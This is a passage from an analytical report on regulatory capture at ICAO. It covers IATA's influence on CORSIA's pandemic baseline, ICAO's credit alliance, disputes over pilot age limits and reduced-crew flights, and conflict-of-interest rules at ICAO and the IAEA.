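The EU's Emissions Trading System (ETS) is stricter than CORSIA. It sets a shrinking cap on emissions and requires companies to hand over an allowance for every tonne they emit. In 2012 the EU tried to apply it to all flights to and from its airports. The United States, China and others objected to paying a European charge on emissions outside Europe, and the EU suspended that part. In 2013 the ICAO Assembly decided to develop a global scheme. Airlines had already committed in 2009 to a cap on net emissions from 2020.

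A single scheme has legitimate advantages for an airline, which files one kind of report, pays once for each tonne, and faces the same rule as its rivals on the same route. Airlines also pay less under CORSIA than under the ETS, because CORSIA charges only for emissions above a baseline. IATA's *Ten Years on from CORSIA Agreement, Governments Must Strengthen the Global Framework* (2026) estimates that a planned extension of the ETS would increase airlines' costs under it by 40 per cent, to €280 billion over 2027 to 2040, which implies about €200 billion without the extension. IATA expects CORSIA to raise at most $120 billion worldwide by the end of the scheme. The periods differ, but the ETS costs more even though it covers far fewer flights.

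The uniform rule was therefore also the cheap one, so the airlines' support for CORSIA does not show whether they valued uniformity or low cost more. Their response to the pandemic is better evidence because it concerned only cost.

### One year under three baselines

The 2016 deal set the baseline at the average of emissions in 2019 and 2020. Then the pandemic grounded most of the world's aircraft. IATA's *COVID-19 and CORSIA* (19 May 2020) forecast that 2020 emissions would fall to about 250 million tonnes, from around 600 million before the crisis. On 30 June 2020 the ICAO Council replaced the average with 2019 emissions alone for the pilot phase. In 2022 the Assembly confirmed that change and set the baseline at 85 per cent of 2019 emissions from 2024.

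With IATA's round figures, in millions of tonnes, a later year with emissions of 560 would look like this:

| Rule | Baseline | Offsets owed at 560 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 2019 and 2020 (Assembly, 2016) | (600 + 250) ÷ 2 = 425 | 135 |
| 2019 alone (Council, 2020) | 600 | 0 |
| 85% of 2019 (Assembly, 2022) | 0.85 × 600 = 510 | 50 |

The example simplifies in three ways. It treats all international flights as covered, but CORSIA counts only routes between participating states. It ignores that ICAO recalculates the baseline as states join, which raised the baseline in 2026 when Dominica and Viet Nam volunteered. It also relies on a forecast made in the middle of the crisis for the 250 figure.

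The same sum can be done with official figures for 2024. Airlines needed up to 55 million credits under ICAO's growth factor, according to Carbon Pulse's *ICAO lowers key CORSIA demand metric, signals over 55 mln credit potential* (2025). Dividing 55 million by the growth factor, 0.154, gives emissions of about 357 million tonnes on covered routes. This puts the baseline at about 302 million tonnes. Emissions on the same routes in 2019 were about 355 million, so traffic had only just recovered. With 2019 alone as the baseline, airlines would have had to offset less than 2 million tonnes for 2024. Under the 2016 rule, with IATA's forecast for 2020, they would have had to offset about 105 million.

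### IATA's paper and the Council's decision

IATA first asked the Council in March 2020 to change the baseline, and set out its case in its paper of 19 May. The table compares that paper with the decision ICAO announced six weeks later (ICAO 2020).

| | IATA, 19 May | ICAO Council, 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2019 emissions alone | 2019 emissions, used in place of the 2020 figure too |
| Duration | The whole scheme | 2021 to 2023, with later phases left to a review in 2022 |
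| Original intention | A lower baseline would no longer reflect ICAO's goal | A lower baseline would "disrespect the originally-agreed intention" of 2016 |
| Cost | Much higher for airlines in every phase | An "inappropriate economic burden" on airlines |
| Participation | Volunteer states might reconsider | Not mentioned |
| Timing | Decide at the June session | Decided at the June session |

The Council accepted IATA's number, its deadline and its two main reasons. The phrase about an inappropriate burden is weak evidence that the Council copied IATA, because IATA had taken it from the Assembly's resolution on CORSIA. The big difference is that the Council's remedy helped only in the first three years, which IATA had specifically argued against.

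The rules already allowed partial relief in the pilot phase, because a government could apply the growth factor to an airline's 2020 emissions instead of its emissions in the year itself. IATA said this would bring only "marginal relief", but in the example it cuts offsets by more than half. The factor under the 2016 rule is 135 ÷ 560, or 0.241. Applied to 250 million tonnes instead of 560 million, it gives offsets of about 60 million tonnes instead of 135 million. IATA was right that this option would have done nothing after 2023.

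The Council also closed off that option by replacing 2020 values with 2019 values throughout, including for an airline's own emissions in this calculation. Because the growth factor was zero, this made no difference to what any airline paid.

### Fifteen billion dollars and 81 million tonnes

IATA estimated that airlines would avoid $15 billion in offsetting costs, Watson (2020) reported for S&P Global. ICCT, the research group that had criticised ICAO's CO2 standard for aircraft, estimated that the change would let airlines emit 81 million tonnes more during the pilot phase, according to Gordon-Harper's policy brief for the International Institute for Sustainable Development.

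The two figures must cover different periods. If 81 million tonnes of credits had cost $15 billion, each credit would have cost $185, but most credits on the market cost a few dollars. IATA's $15 billion makes sense only for the whole scheme. In the example, the baseline is 175 million tonnes a year lower, or about 2.6 billion tonnes over the fifteen years to 2035, which puts the price at a little under $6 a tonne. The Council's decision covered only three of those years, so it saved airlines a small part of the sum the press reported.

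The $15 billion was therefore a good measure of what IATA wanted, and a poor measure of what it obtained in June 2020.

### Whether the Council had the power

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American environmental group, argued before the decision that the Council had no authority to make it. Under the Chicago Convention, the Council must carry out the Assembly's directions. The Assembly had formally set the baseline in 2016 and reaffirmed it in 2019. It had also scheduled reviews every three years from 2022, after which the Council could recommend adjustments to the Assembly. EDF concluded that the Council could propose a new baseline but not adopt one.

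ICAO relied on a safeguard clause in the 2019 resolution, which IATA had read as authorizing the Council to identify means of protecting airlines from an inappropriate burden. EDF pointed out that the full text asks the Council to decide the criteria for such action and to identify "possible means", and that the Council had not published any criteria.

The clause does give the Council some role, since it would be odd to ask it to define when a safeguard applies and then forbid it to apply the safeguard. But "possible means" reads more naturally as a list of options than as a power to adopt one. The wording of the decision suggests that the Council saw this difficulty. It kept the Assembly's formula for the baseline, an average of two years, but used the 2019 figure for both.

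EDF's practical point is harder to answer. The Council could have waited for all 193 members to meet at the Assembly due in 2022, because airlines did not have to cancel any credits for the pilot phase until early 2025. IATA had argued before the vote that airlines needed to know their costs before the scheme started in January 2021. That is a real commercial interest, but no payment was due before the Assembly met. After the vote, Annie Petsonk, in EDF's *ICAO Council Bows to Aviation Industry Request to Rewrite First Three Years*, called the decision a troubling precedent for the legitimacy of ICAO's rule-making.

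EDF took a side in the dispute. It belongs to the coalition that represents environmental groups at ICAO, and it signed an open letter with carbon-market companies that would have sold more credits under the old baseline.

### What states would have done without IATA

Governments would probably have changed the baseline anyway. In the spring of 2020 many of them were spending billions to keep their airlines in business, and they had little reason to increase those airlines' costs. Nobody had intended in 2016 to tie the scheme to a pandemic. On 9 June 2020 the Council of the EU backed 2019 as the only baseline year. According to CMS, the Council wanted to keep the scheme at a similar level of ambition and keep states committed to the pilot phase. IATA had made both arguments three weeks earlier, but officials could have reached them independently from the figures.

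But governments that agreed on the need for relief could still have used the existing option for the pilot phase, waited for the Assembly, or chosen a baseline between the two extremes, as they did two years later. Instead, the Council chose the version that was cheapest for airlines, within weeks of the date IATA had asked for. IATA most plausibly influenced the choice of baseline and the speed of the decision, and least plausibly the decision to act at all.

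The preference-attainment formula gives the same impression. IATA's preferred baseline was 600, and the 2016 rule gave 425. The Council's decision for the pilot phase matched IATA's preference, so it scores the maximum, 175 − 0 = 175. The Assembly's later figure of 510 scores 175 − 90 = 85, about half the maximum. IATA therefore did better with the Council's 36 governments during the crisis than with the full Assembly during the recovery. This is only one comparison, and the recovery alone could explain the difference, since the baseline that seemed like reasonable relief in 2020 seemed too lenient once air traffic had recovered.

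Carpenter and Moss would not call the June decision capture on this evidence, because their test begins with what the public interest required, and reasonable people disagreed about that. EDF took "carbon-neutral growth from 2020" to mean holding emissions at their actual 2020 level, while IATA took it to mean the level that governments in 2016 had expected for 2020. The stronger charge of capture concerns the option that airlines would have preferred from 2024, but the Assembly rejected that option.

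How do the four premises fare?

- Only governments decided, in the Council and then in the Assembly, although the smaller body acted first on a matter that the larger one had settled.
- Nobody outside can tell how independent their representatives were. The two published texts do not reveal the instructions that 36 governments gave, and the committee that supplies CORSIA's technical work meets in private.
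- Governments could check the content for themselves. The airlines' figure for 2020 was a forecast, but any ministry could do the sum on one sheet of paper. The airlines got what they wanted in the pilot phase without the advantage in data that aircraft manufacturers have.
- Governments judge compliance only in part. An airline hires the verifier that checks its emissions, and its government then makes what ICAO calls an "order of magnitude check".

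### What airlines have owed since 2021

Airlines had no offsets to buy for 2021, 2022 or 2023 because emissions stayed below the 2019 level. EDF had predicted that the switch to a 2019 baseline would delay offsetting by three to five years, and it was delayed by three. If that baseline had stayed, the delay would have lasted at least four years, with only a very small obligation for 2024.

Airlines' first real offsetting obligation was for 2024. In November 2025 ICAO calculated that emissions that year had exceeded the baseline by 60 million tonnes, according to Carbon Pulse's *ICAO publishes 2024 aviation sector growth factor, indicates strong CORSIA demand* (2025). In December it lowered the sector growth factor to a level that implies up to 55 million tonnes. ICAO had data from 128 states and estimated the emissions of ten more.

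ICAO was due to publish the 2025 factor by 31 October 2026. The day before that deadline, IATA was still using an estimate. ATC News' *CORSIA* (2026) reports IATA's forecast of 169.5 to 214.8 million tonnes for 2024 to 2026 combined. Subtracting 55 million for 2024 leaves roughly 115 to 160 million for 2025 and 2026, or an average of 57 to 80 million a year. IATA expected 2026 to be moderately below 2025, partly because geopolitical disruption had reduced traffic. Airlines have until January 2028 to cancel the credits for all three years.

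### ICAO joins the airlines' credit alliance

Airlines may struggle to find that many credits. Only about 43 million were available at the end of October 2026, against expected demand of around 200 million, according to CAPA's *IATA reports offsetting demand of up to 214m tonnes of CO2*. The main bottleneck is getting letters of authorisation from host countries. By August 2026 governments had issued 42 letters covering 72 million credits, up from 40 million at the start of the year.

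IATA has organised a Supporting Alliance to speed this up. Its members aim to raise supply to between 225 and 250 million credits by spring 2027 and help host countries with the paperwork. IATA published a list of members when the alliance had 50. Five were governments (Britain, Guyana, Madagascar, Zambia and Zimbabwe), and most of the others were airlines or companies that develop, certify, trade or insure credits. Airbus was one of three sponsors paying for the help to host countries.

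On 13 October 2026, at its sustainability conference in Brussels, IATA announced that ICAO had joined an alliance supporting the supply of CORSIA credits. The alliance then had more than 80 members. Tetsuya Tanaka, ICAO's deputy director for the environment, said ICAO was ensuring that enough credits would be available (ATC News, *ICAO Joins Supporting Alliance for CORSIA EEU Supply*, 2026).

ICAO has a defensible reason to take part in the alliance. If credits run out, airlines cannot comply, and governments may give up on the scheme. The alliance's stated work also concerns letters from host countries, not ICAO's criteria for what counts as a good credit.

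The arrangement still creates a potential conflict of interest. The ICAO Council decides which programmes may sell credits to airlines, and two of the ten approved programmes, Gold Standard and Climate Action Reserve, were in the alliance before ICAO joined. Airlines benefit from a large supply of credits because it keeps prices down, but strict quality review reduces that supply. ICAO's staff now share a supply target with the buyers and sellers whose market its Council regulates. Conflicts could arise soon, since 25 organisations have applied to supply credits for 2027 to 2029. If the Council begins approving programmes against the advice of its Technical Advisory Body, or that body relaxes its criteria while supply is short, it would be reasonable to ask whether the alliance influenced the decision. Neither has come to light so far.

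### ICAO and IATA against the EU's proposal

On 17 July 2026 the European Commission proposed that, from 2029, the ETS also cover flights between Europe and destinations within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt. Lecca (2026), in *UN rejects EU carbon pricing for flights to Middle East*, explains that this would include Istanbul and Dubai but exclude more distant countries, such as the United States and China. The Commission had considered covering all departing flights but met opposition.

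ICAO criticised the proposal the same day, saying it would undermine the only globally harmonised measure and risk charging airlines twice for the same emissions. It had already written to the Commission's president in May, according to Lecca, and publicly appealed against regional measures on 6 July. In the statement reprinted in ATC News' *IATA* (2026), IATA said it was "deeply frustrated" and accused the EU of repeating a historic error. In its anniversary statement in October, IATA asked the EU to drop both the extension and a plan to help other countries set up comparable systems.

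The 2025 Assembly endorsed CORSIA as the single global measure, as IATA had asked, and called on ICAO and its members to express concern about duplicate measures, including taxes and levies. ICAO can therefore say that it is following its members' instructions when it raises such concerns. Airlines now cite ICAO in support of a policy that their own industry requested. The Association of Asia Pacific Airlines, for example, responded to the Commission by saying that it shared ICAO's concerns, eGlobal Travel Media reports.

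Governments have their own reasons to object, and some own airlines. Saudi Arabia and Qatar opposed the EU's plan at the ICAO Assembly in November 2026, according to *Ausweitung des EU-Emissionshandels stößt bei ICAO-Versammlung auf Widerstand* (2026). Both own large airlines that fly to Europe, and their main airports lie within the 5,000 kilometres. Qatar Airways is also a member of IATA's credit alliance.

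Europe's own airlines have had less success. Agence Europe's *16 CEOs of European airlines oppose extension of ETS to extra-European flights* reports that the heads of 16 of them wrote to the Commission in June to oppose any extension. The Commission proposed one anyway, though its distance limit exempts all longer routes, including those to the United States. Lecca noted that a wider extension was likely to anger that trading partner, so pressure from foreign governments may have counted for more than the airlines' letter. The proposal still needs the support of the EU's member states, and Beveridge & Diamond's *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe* describes it as far from final.

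According to ATAG (2026), the newsletter of an aviation industry coalition, the EU has used the opt-out in the Chicago Convention by filing differences that exempt flights within the EU from CORSIA. Double charging could also be solved, since either CORSIA or the EU's own scheme could deduct what an airline pays under the other, which leaves a dispute over who sets the price.

### Two verdicts after ten years

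*Joint letter aviation ETS scope extension* (April 2026), which supports extending the EU ETS to all departing flights, says that CORSIA lets airlines and governments "claim progress at low cost" while they delay investment in real cuts. It also says that the 2025 Assembly adopted nothing to strengthen the scheme, and that the 126 states then committed to it accounted for only 66 per cent of global CO2 emissions from aviation, below the threshold in EU law.

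Marie Owens Thomsen, IATA's chief economist, called CORSIA "a landmark achievement" in October and praised it as a global solution that preserves fair competition. IATA also expected the scheme to have "mitigated approximately 200 million tonnes of CO2" by the end of 2026. But airlines owed nothing for the first three years, and they have until January 2028 to cancel credits for the other three, so the 200 million tonnes are an obligation they have yet to meet. Most of the credits did not exist when IATA made the statement.

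The complaint about coverage may soon be out of date, because more states must take part from 2027 and IATA expects the scheme to cover about 85 per cent of global emissions. The complaint about cost is stronger, because even under the Assembly's stricter baseline, airlines had to offset only about 15 per cent of their 2024 emissions on covered routes.

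## Pilots, controllers and environmental groups as counterweights

Airlines faced few organised opponents inside ICAO when governments set the terms of CORSIA. On safety questions they face pilots and controllers, whose federations also attend ICAO meetings and often disagree with them. Such a group is a counterweight if it takes part in drafting the rule, knows enough technically to dispute the firms' claims, and has different interests from theirs. A government that cannot check every claim can then use disagreements between the group and the firms to decide which ones to check.

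Neutral experts and counterweights both have the relevant knowledge, but only a counterweight has a stake in the result. That stake gives it a reason to look for weaknesses in a draft and also to exaggerate them. A group works as a counterweight only where its interests differ from the firms'. According to ICAO's *Report of the Technical Commission on Agenda Item 24* (2025), the airlines, manufacturers and pilots jointly presented a paper on late accident reports at the 2025 Assembly, and IATA co-sponsored the pilots' and transport workers' paper on fatigue. On these subjects, the unions contributed practical knowledge but did not oppose the firms.

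### What the three federations can do

Three federations represent staff at ICAO: IFALPA for airline pilots, IFATCA for air traffic controllers, and the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), which has more than 250 affiliated aviation unions. The table draws on IFATCA's list of its panels and on ITF's *A Trade Union Guide to ICAO*, written around 2021.

| | Air Navigation Commission | Panels and expert groups |
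|---|---|---|
| IFALPA | Takes part without a vote | Nominates voting members, for example to the Dangerous Goods Panel |
| IFATCA | Takes part without a vote | Member of 12 panels, including flight operations and safety management |
| ITF | No seat, but hoped to gain one | Takes part in the air traffic management panel and in groups on cabin safety and economic regulation |

None of the three can vote at the Assembly, but their papers may propose items for ICAO's work programme, as IFATCA's *How ICAO works* explains. The ITF guide advises unions to find the official in their government who deals with ICAO and to stay in touch even when that government disagrees with them. It recommends concentrating on Council members, because each can bring smaller states with it. Companies also work through their own governments.

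IFATCA has no seat on six panels: airworthiness, accident investigation, dangerous goods, navigation systems, frequency spectrum and information management. Its absence from airworthiness is understandable, since controllers neither fly nor maintain aircraft. But controllers depend on radio frequencies and navigation systems every day, and nobody from IFATCA helps write the first drafts on those panels. The likely cause is a shortage of people, since IFATCA follows the list with an invitation to volunteers. The ITF guide also mentions limited resources.

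### Airline pilots over 65

In 2006 ICAO raised the age limit for airline pilots on international flights from 60 to 65, provided another pilot on the crew was under 60. IATA (2022) asked the Assembly for a review of the evidence behind the limit, and ICAO (2024) published a paper on the subject by Canada, co-sponsored by five other states and IATA. In August 2025 IATA proposed a limit of 67, again provided another pilot was under 65.

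IATA's *Proposition de hausser l'âge limite des pilotes en équipage multiple* (2025) argues for raising the age limit for pilots in multi-crew operations. It cites evidence that people live longer and have healthier hearts than in the 20th century, that pilots are healthier than the general population, and that serious incapacitation in flight has become rarer over 30 years. Canada, Australia and New Zealand have had no upper age limit for 20 to 30 years, and IATA reported no increase there in safety events involving older pilots. The paper adds that mental illness and substance abuse, the main medical worries for future fatal accidents, tend to affect younger people. Its commercial argument is that airlines need more pilots than they can find.

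IATA listed the standardised collection of pilots' medical data among the safeguards that would accompany the higher age limit. According to FLYING's *What Different Nations Are Saying About Raising Pilot Retirement Age*, IFALPA objected and called for "significant scientific research" and a clear safety case before any change. It said that raising the limit first was inconsistent with ICAO's working methods.

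ICAO's own survey supported the objection. Its medical staff asked all 193 states about older pilots, and ICAO (2025) reported that only 70 had replied after seven months. Only one completed all the data tables. In 19 states, the licensing doctors had no process for learning about incapacitation in flight. ICAO concluded that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" and that the data were too limited for an evidence-informed decision on the age limit.

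The record of three countries cannot settle the question. Suppose 1 in 100 pilots under 65 has a disabling medical event each year, and the true rate among those aged 65 and 66 is 1.2 in 100. A study would need about 43,000 pilot-years in each age group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With 500 pilots aged 65 and 66, collecting the data for the older group would take 86 years. IATA's observation is consistent with no extra risk and also with a modest one.

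New Zealand, Japan, Algeria, Jordan, Uruguay, Cuba, Mauritania and Egypt supported IATA in the debate, some with conditions. Iran opposed the change, while India, China and Colombia raised concerns. The United States did not comment, although Senator Ted Cruz had urged President Trump that week to support the higher limit.

The Technical Commission found the medical science inconclusive, supported more data collection and sent IATA's paper to expert groups. The pilot age limit therefore stays at 65. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), which represents American and Canadian pilots, wrote in *ICAO Rejects Airline Industry Proposal to Raise Pilot Retirement Age* (2025) that the Assembly had "soundly rejected" the paper. Reynaert, IATA's head of external affairs, thought the outcome showed the direction in which states should move. Both accounts go too far, because the Commission declined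 to raise the limit but wanted the data gathered in a way that could safely support considering a future increase. *Outcomes of the 42nd ICAO Assembly (AVMED)*, a summary by ICAO's medical chief, Jordaan, shortens this to supporting "a global increase in age limit in a safe manner", which makes the increase sound like the goal. ICAO has to report back to the Assembly in 2028.

IFALPA probably did not decide the result. In ICAO's survey, 50 states were not considering a higher limit, six were, and seven already applied one. ICAO's Secretariat also told the meeting that the science was inconclusive. Even without the pilots' argument, governments had enough reason to wait, although IFALPA stated the procedural objection most clearly.

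Unions may have had more effect in Washington. In July 2025 the Trump administration nominated Jeffrey Anderson, a former Delta pilot, as ambassador to ICAO. ALPA called him unqualified and pointed out that he had supported a higher retirement age. He never had a confirmation hearing, and *White House withdraws former Delta pilot for international aviation post* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the White House withdrew the nomination on 17 September 2026 without giving a reason. *Pilotengewerkschaft bringt Trumps ICAO-Kandidaten Anderson zu Fall*, on the German news site airliners.de, attributes the withdrawal to the union's resistance and adds that the post had been vacant since July 2022. The union's role is plausible, but the timing alone does not establish it. If ALPA did block him, it influenced who spoke for a government at ICAO, which is what critics accuse companies of doing.

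### One pilot at the controls

Long flights usually carry a third pilot so that crew members can take turns resting. Under extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), two pilots would be enough, because one would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. Single-pilot operations would rely on one pilot for the whole flight. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* attributes the eMCO proposals to aircraft manufacturers, with support from some airlines. Manufacturers could sell aircraft that need fewer pilots as cheaper to operate. There is also a safety argument for studying the idea, because automation has helped to reduce accidents before.

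Governments and other participants raised the question at ICAO's 2022 Assembly. One working paper published by ICAO asked for a common operating concept for eMCO, a list of the ICAO rules blocking it, and a plan for introducing it. European states submitted their own paper (ICAO, 2022) on how regulators should preserve aviation's safety record as these concepts emerged. A critical paper, also published by ICAO, warned that changing the two-pilot minimum would take extensive ICAO resources, while keeping it would take none.

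The European regulator, EASA, began a research project in 2021 and commissioned the risk assessment from the Dutch and German aerospace research centres. *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) sets out the results. EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that eMCO was as safe as flying with two pilots. It had already moved its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, 2025) when it paused the work until further research and new cockpit technology were available (AIN, *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research*, 2025).

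EASA found that eMCO could not currently be proven safe, not that it would be dangerous in every possible cockpit. The information paper that IFALPA submitted to the 2025 Assembly with the controllers and transport workers quoted the risk assessment accurately, including the word "currently", and listed the risks that worried EASA, among them workload, fatigue and a lone pilot falling ill. But the paper also doubted whether those risks could ever be managed, which goes beyond the study. The Assembly noted the paper and took no decision on it.

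Nobody presented a paper in favour of eMCO that year. In ALPA's *RCO Update The Fight to Keep Two Pilots on the Flight Deck* (2025), the union's president credits the pilots' preparation and allies. EASA's conclusion, published about three months before the Assembly opened, explains this at least as well, because it left supporters with little evidence to present. ALPA expects the idea to return through ICAO's panels and working groups, "where ideas slip in—or get stopped". The pilots' international campaign therefore combines publicity with work inside ICAO, as IFALPA's *Reduced Crew Operations* describes. The ITF joined the campaign in December 2026.

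### Safety or jobs

Both disputes involve jobs. Reduced crews would mean fewer pilots on each flight, so the unions have an obvious financial interest in that dispute. A higher age limit gives older members two more years of pay but makes younger ones wait longer for promotion, and AvGeekery describes a generational divide among pilots over the change. An opinion article in FLYING attributes the American unions' opposition to their leaders' self-interest and argues that no substantive data support any fixed limit.

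The unions' financial interest is a reason to look for independent support for their safety argument, though it does not make the argument wrong. In both cases, a body with no pilots' jobs to protect reached a similar view of the evidence. ICAO's medical staff thought the data on older pilots were too limited, and EASA could not find adequate proof for eMCO. Neither endorsed the unions' stronger statements.

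An outsider can also ask what evidence would change a union's mind. IFALPA made its position on the age limit conditional on research and a safety case, which airlines and governments could in principle supply. The ITF's resolution of October 2024 directs it to oppose eMCO and any future cut to crew requirements. No improvement in cockpit design would satisfy that instruction, so it suggests a wish to protect jobs, or a belief that two people will always be safer than one, more than a judgement about a particular aircraft.

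A union that supports safety measures even when no jobs are at risk deserves more trust on safety than one that objects only when jobs are. IFALPA, for example, supported the ban on lithium battery cargo in 2015. Pilots gained no jobs from the ban, but they would have been on board during a fire.

The demand for proof also suits anyone who prefers the existing rule. Nobody has shown that an age limit of 65 is better than 64 or 66. A rule with a good safety record deserves some presumption in its favour, but a union that demands proof for 67 should accept that the data collected will also be used to test 65. IATA's motives need the same scrutiny, since it made its medical case while complaining about a shortage of pilots.

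### Environmental groups, bereaved families and passengers

Environmental groups have the clearest conflict with airlines over emissions, and the weakest position at ICAO. Their coalition, ICSA, has the only environmental seat at ICAO's climate meetings, whereas at least five environmental groups took part in the equivalent shipping talks, as Eco-Business reported in 2022. ICSA can draw on the expertise of several member organisations, but they must agree on one position and share one delegation, which industry associations' delegates outnumbered by 14 to 1 in 2025. If the coalition lacks a specialist on engine emissions, no other environmental group can send one.

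Airline staff cannot fully replace environmental groups, because their jobs depend on people continuing to fly. The ITF guide does question CORSIA's environmental value, since the scheme leaves out domestic flights, which produce around a third of the industry's emissions. That criticism is useful, but unions do not send people to Montréal to campaign on climate.

A federation of crash victims' families submitted a paper to the 2025 Assembly on late accident reports, with Kazakhstan and the airports' association as co-sponsors. Airlines, manufacturers and pilots wanted the same thing, so the paper is little evidence of what families could achieve when the industry opposes them. Families also usually organise after an accident, long after ICAO wrote the relevant rule.

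Passengers have no general organisation at ICAO, so others claim to speak for them. Cruz argued that the age limit raises costs for consumers, while ALPA's president said that passengers had not agreed to lose the second pilot. Passengers probably want both low fares and safe flights. A consumer body could tell governments how much of one passengers would give up for the other, which neither airlines nor unions can do credibly.

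### Who plays this part at the IAEA

The best-documented observers at the IAEA's safety standards committees come from industry, although the Agency could also invite a union or an environmental group. Nuclear workers have at least an indirect voice, because the International Labour Organization, where unions and employers vote alongside governments, co-sponsored the IAEA's basic radiation protection requirements. This helps workers on radiation dose limits, but much less on reactor design or licensing.

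Opposing industry therefore falls mainly to governments, and some are well placed to do it. Austria has banned nuclear power stations since 1978. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 and still commented on the draft licensing guide. Their representatives help approve the standards, which no union can do at ICAO. But their positions can change after an election, and officials in a country without reactors gradually lose their knowledge of how plants run. A regulator may see that a procedure exists without knowing, as a shift supervisor might, that the night crew cannot follow it.

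A gap that suits operators can survive every round of comments if nobody present has both the knowledge to spot it and a reason to speak up. The IAEA could invite a federation of plant workers to the committee on nuclear safety, but its rules require observers to pay their own way. If the federation has no travel budget, its seat might be empty, as IFATCA's is on six of ICAO's panels.

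## Conflict-of-interest rules in intergovernmental bodies

An intergovernmental body can restrict what people with a commercial stake may do at its meetings, though it cannot guarantee that someone at every meeting will oppose the firms. Such restrictions usually start from the idea of a conflict of interest, which a person has when a second interest could bias a judgement they have a duty to make impartially, whether or not it does. The World Health Assembly's *Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (2016), which governs how the World Health Organization (WHO) deals with companies, foundations, universities and campaign groups, extends the idea to cases where people might reasonably suspect a bias. It treats a conflict as a risk of improper conduct, not proof of it.

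A Boeing engineer on ICAO's Dangerous Goods Panel would have a conflict of interest over any rule that made Boeing's aircraft more expensive to build, even if the engineer voted for it. An airline association that argues for a cheaper rule as an observer has an interest but no conflict, because nobody expects it to be impartial. A conflict arises when the association's nominee joins the panel and has to vote in a personal capacity. WHO's framework blurs this difference by also using "conflict of interest" for a clash between an outside organisation's aims and WHO's own. IBFAN (2024), a network that campaigns against the marketing of baby formula, calls WHO's definition "confusing and incorrect".

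A body can respond to a conflict in four ways:

- **Disclosure:** people state who employs or funds them.
- **Recusal:** someone with a conflict stays out of one decision but keeps the post.
- **Exclusion:** the body refuses a place to a person, or to a whole industry.
- **Cooling-off:** someone must wait before moving between the regulator and a firm.

Disclosure costs a body no expertise, but it changes nothing unless somebody acts on the information.

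### ICAO's committee on external parties

ICAO gives its member states detailed advice on conflicts of interest. Its *Consideration of Other Items on the General Work Programme* (2018) lists situations to watch for, such as officials having a financial stake in an airline. Two of the listed situations have already occurred in aviation: a firm's employees carrying out regulatory work, as Boeing's did on the 737 MAX, and a state controlling both the regulator and an operator. Annex 19, on safety management, requires every state to give its safety inspectors guidance on avoiding conflicts. In 2026 the ICAO Council added guidance on accident investigations where a conflict could undermine confidence in the findings. One option is for the government to delegate the investigation, according to ATC News' *ICAO strengthens global framework for accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest*.

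This advice concerns inspectors and investigators at home. It does not reach the people whom the same governments send to Montréal to write standards.

ICAO protects itself mainly through its Policy on Interactions with External Parties, which binds its staff when they make agreements with outsiders. The Council revised and renamed an older policy on "third parties" in 2017, according to the *Report on ICAO Council 210th session* by Poland's Civil Aviation Authority. ICAO must investigate potential partners and assess the risks, including "undue influence on standard-setting" and favouritism, according to Uniting Aviation's *The Mandate and Key Initiatives*. The Committee on Cooperation with External Parties, made up of four Council representatives, examines proposed agreements and requests to use ICAO's name or emblem, and reports to the President of the Council, who decides.

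Governments therefore enforce the policy themselves, which is a strength. But the policy has exceptions, and ICAO accepts that informal cooperation needs no written agreement. Alliances that ICAO joins may also run under their own terms of reference. IATA's alliance to increase the supply of CORSIA credits, which ICAO joined in October 2026, is a good test of the policy. Its members include programmes whose credits the Council approves, so it poses the risks named in the policy. If the committee examined the alliance, publishing its assessment would show how it weighed those risks.

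*Review of Management and Administration in the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO)* (Lozinskiy, 2019), written for the Joint Inspection Unit, the United Nations system's external oversight body, found the committee too burdensome. The committee met weekly, took considerable staff time to support, and examined agreements with member states and other UN agencies as well as with companies. Lozinskiy also thought that it took operational decisions away from the Secretary General, and noted that the policy was broader than the UN's guidelines on working with business.

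Lozinskiy was looking for inefficiency, so the review is good evidence of the committee's workload, but not of whether the committee ever stopped a company from gaining influence over a standard. A committee that spends its time on agreements with UN agencies has less time to examine airlines and sponsors, which pose the greatest risk, so a narrower remit might make it stricter with them.

The review also found that ICAO had no professional investigator in 2018. The Council agreed to create the post, but its Human Resources Committee had the plan put on hold and suggested using outside investigators in the meantime. ICAO had 95 secondees in 2017. Together with consultants and contractors, they made up about a third of its workforce, up from 18 per cent in 2010. Lozinskiy worried about the effect on institutional memory. The increase also meant that ICAO had more people whose next employer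 might have a stake in their work, while nobody on the staff had the job of investigating false declarations.

### Sponsors and advisers at ICAO

Companies can also sponsor ICAO's events. ICAO's sponsorship page invites them to "present your products and services to our 193 Member States". The sponsorship tiers run from bronze to platinum, with a separate tier for sponsoring the delegates' bags. Sponsors have also included a government body, the United Arab Emirates' civil aviation regulator.

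An ICAO brochure on innovation partnerships lists "Influence & Visibility" among the benefits and offers partners places in advisory discussions about ICAO's approach to innovation. A sponsor gets no vote on a standard. Still, ICAO is advertising influence to partners while its policy on external parties treats undue influence as a risk.

The Council also holds regular sessions with industry leaders, who give "strategic advice and recommendations" under the innovation policy ICAO adopted in March 2025 (ICAO, 2025). One purpose is to help ICAO keep up with inventions that may affect its priorities and workload. ICAO needs to hear about new aircraft early because a standard takes years to write, but firms that help choose the subjects also gain a head start on the drafting. The policy on external parties applies to this cooperation too, but it offers little protection when the Council, whose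 representatives run the committee, is asking for the advice.

### The IAEA's rules for staff and partners

Article VII of the IAEA's Statute forbids the Director General and staff from seeking or receiving instructions from outside the Agency, and member states promise not to try to influence them. The Director General and staff also may not reveal industrial secrets they learn at work, which protects firms that supply data. The Director General enforces these duties among the staff and answers to the Board of Governors. The ban on instructions is least effective for cost-free experts, whose contract extensions may need the donor state's agreement.

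The IAEA's 2015 partnership guidelines allow it to work with companies. Makers of radiotherapy and imaging machines, for example, support Rays of Hope, the IAEA's programme to extend cancer care in poorer countries, which may bring them customers. Since the IAEA also publishes safety standards for medical uses of radiation, it has a reason to keep the staff who manage such partnerships apart from those who draft the standards. The main safeguard on the committees that review the drafts is still that only government representatives approve them.

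### Evidence but not advice at WHO

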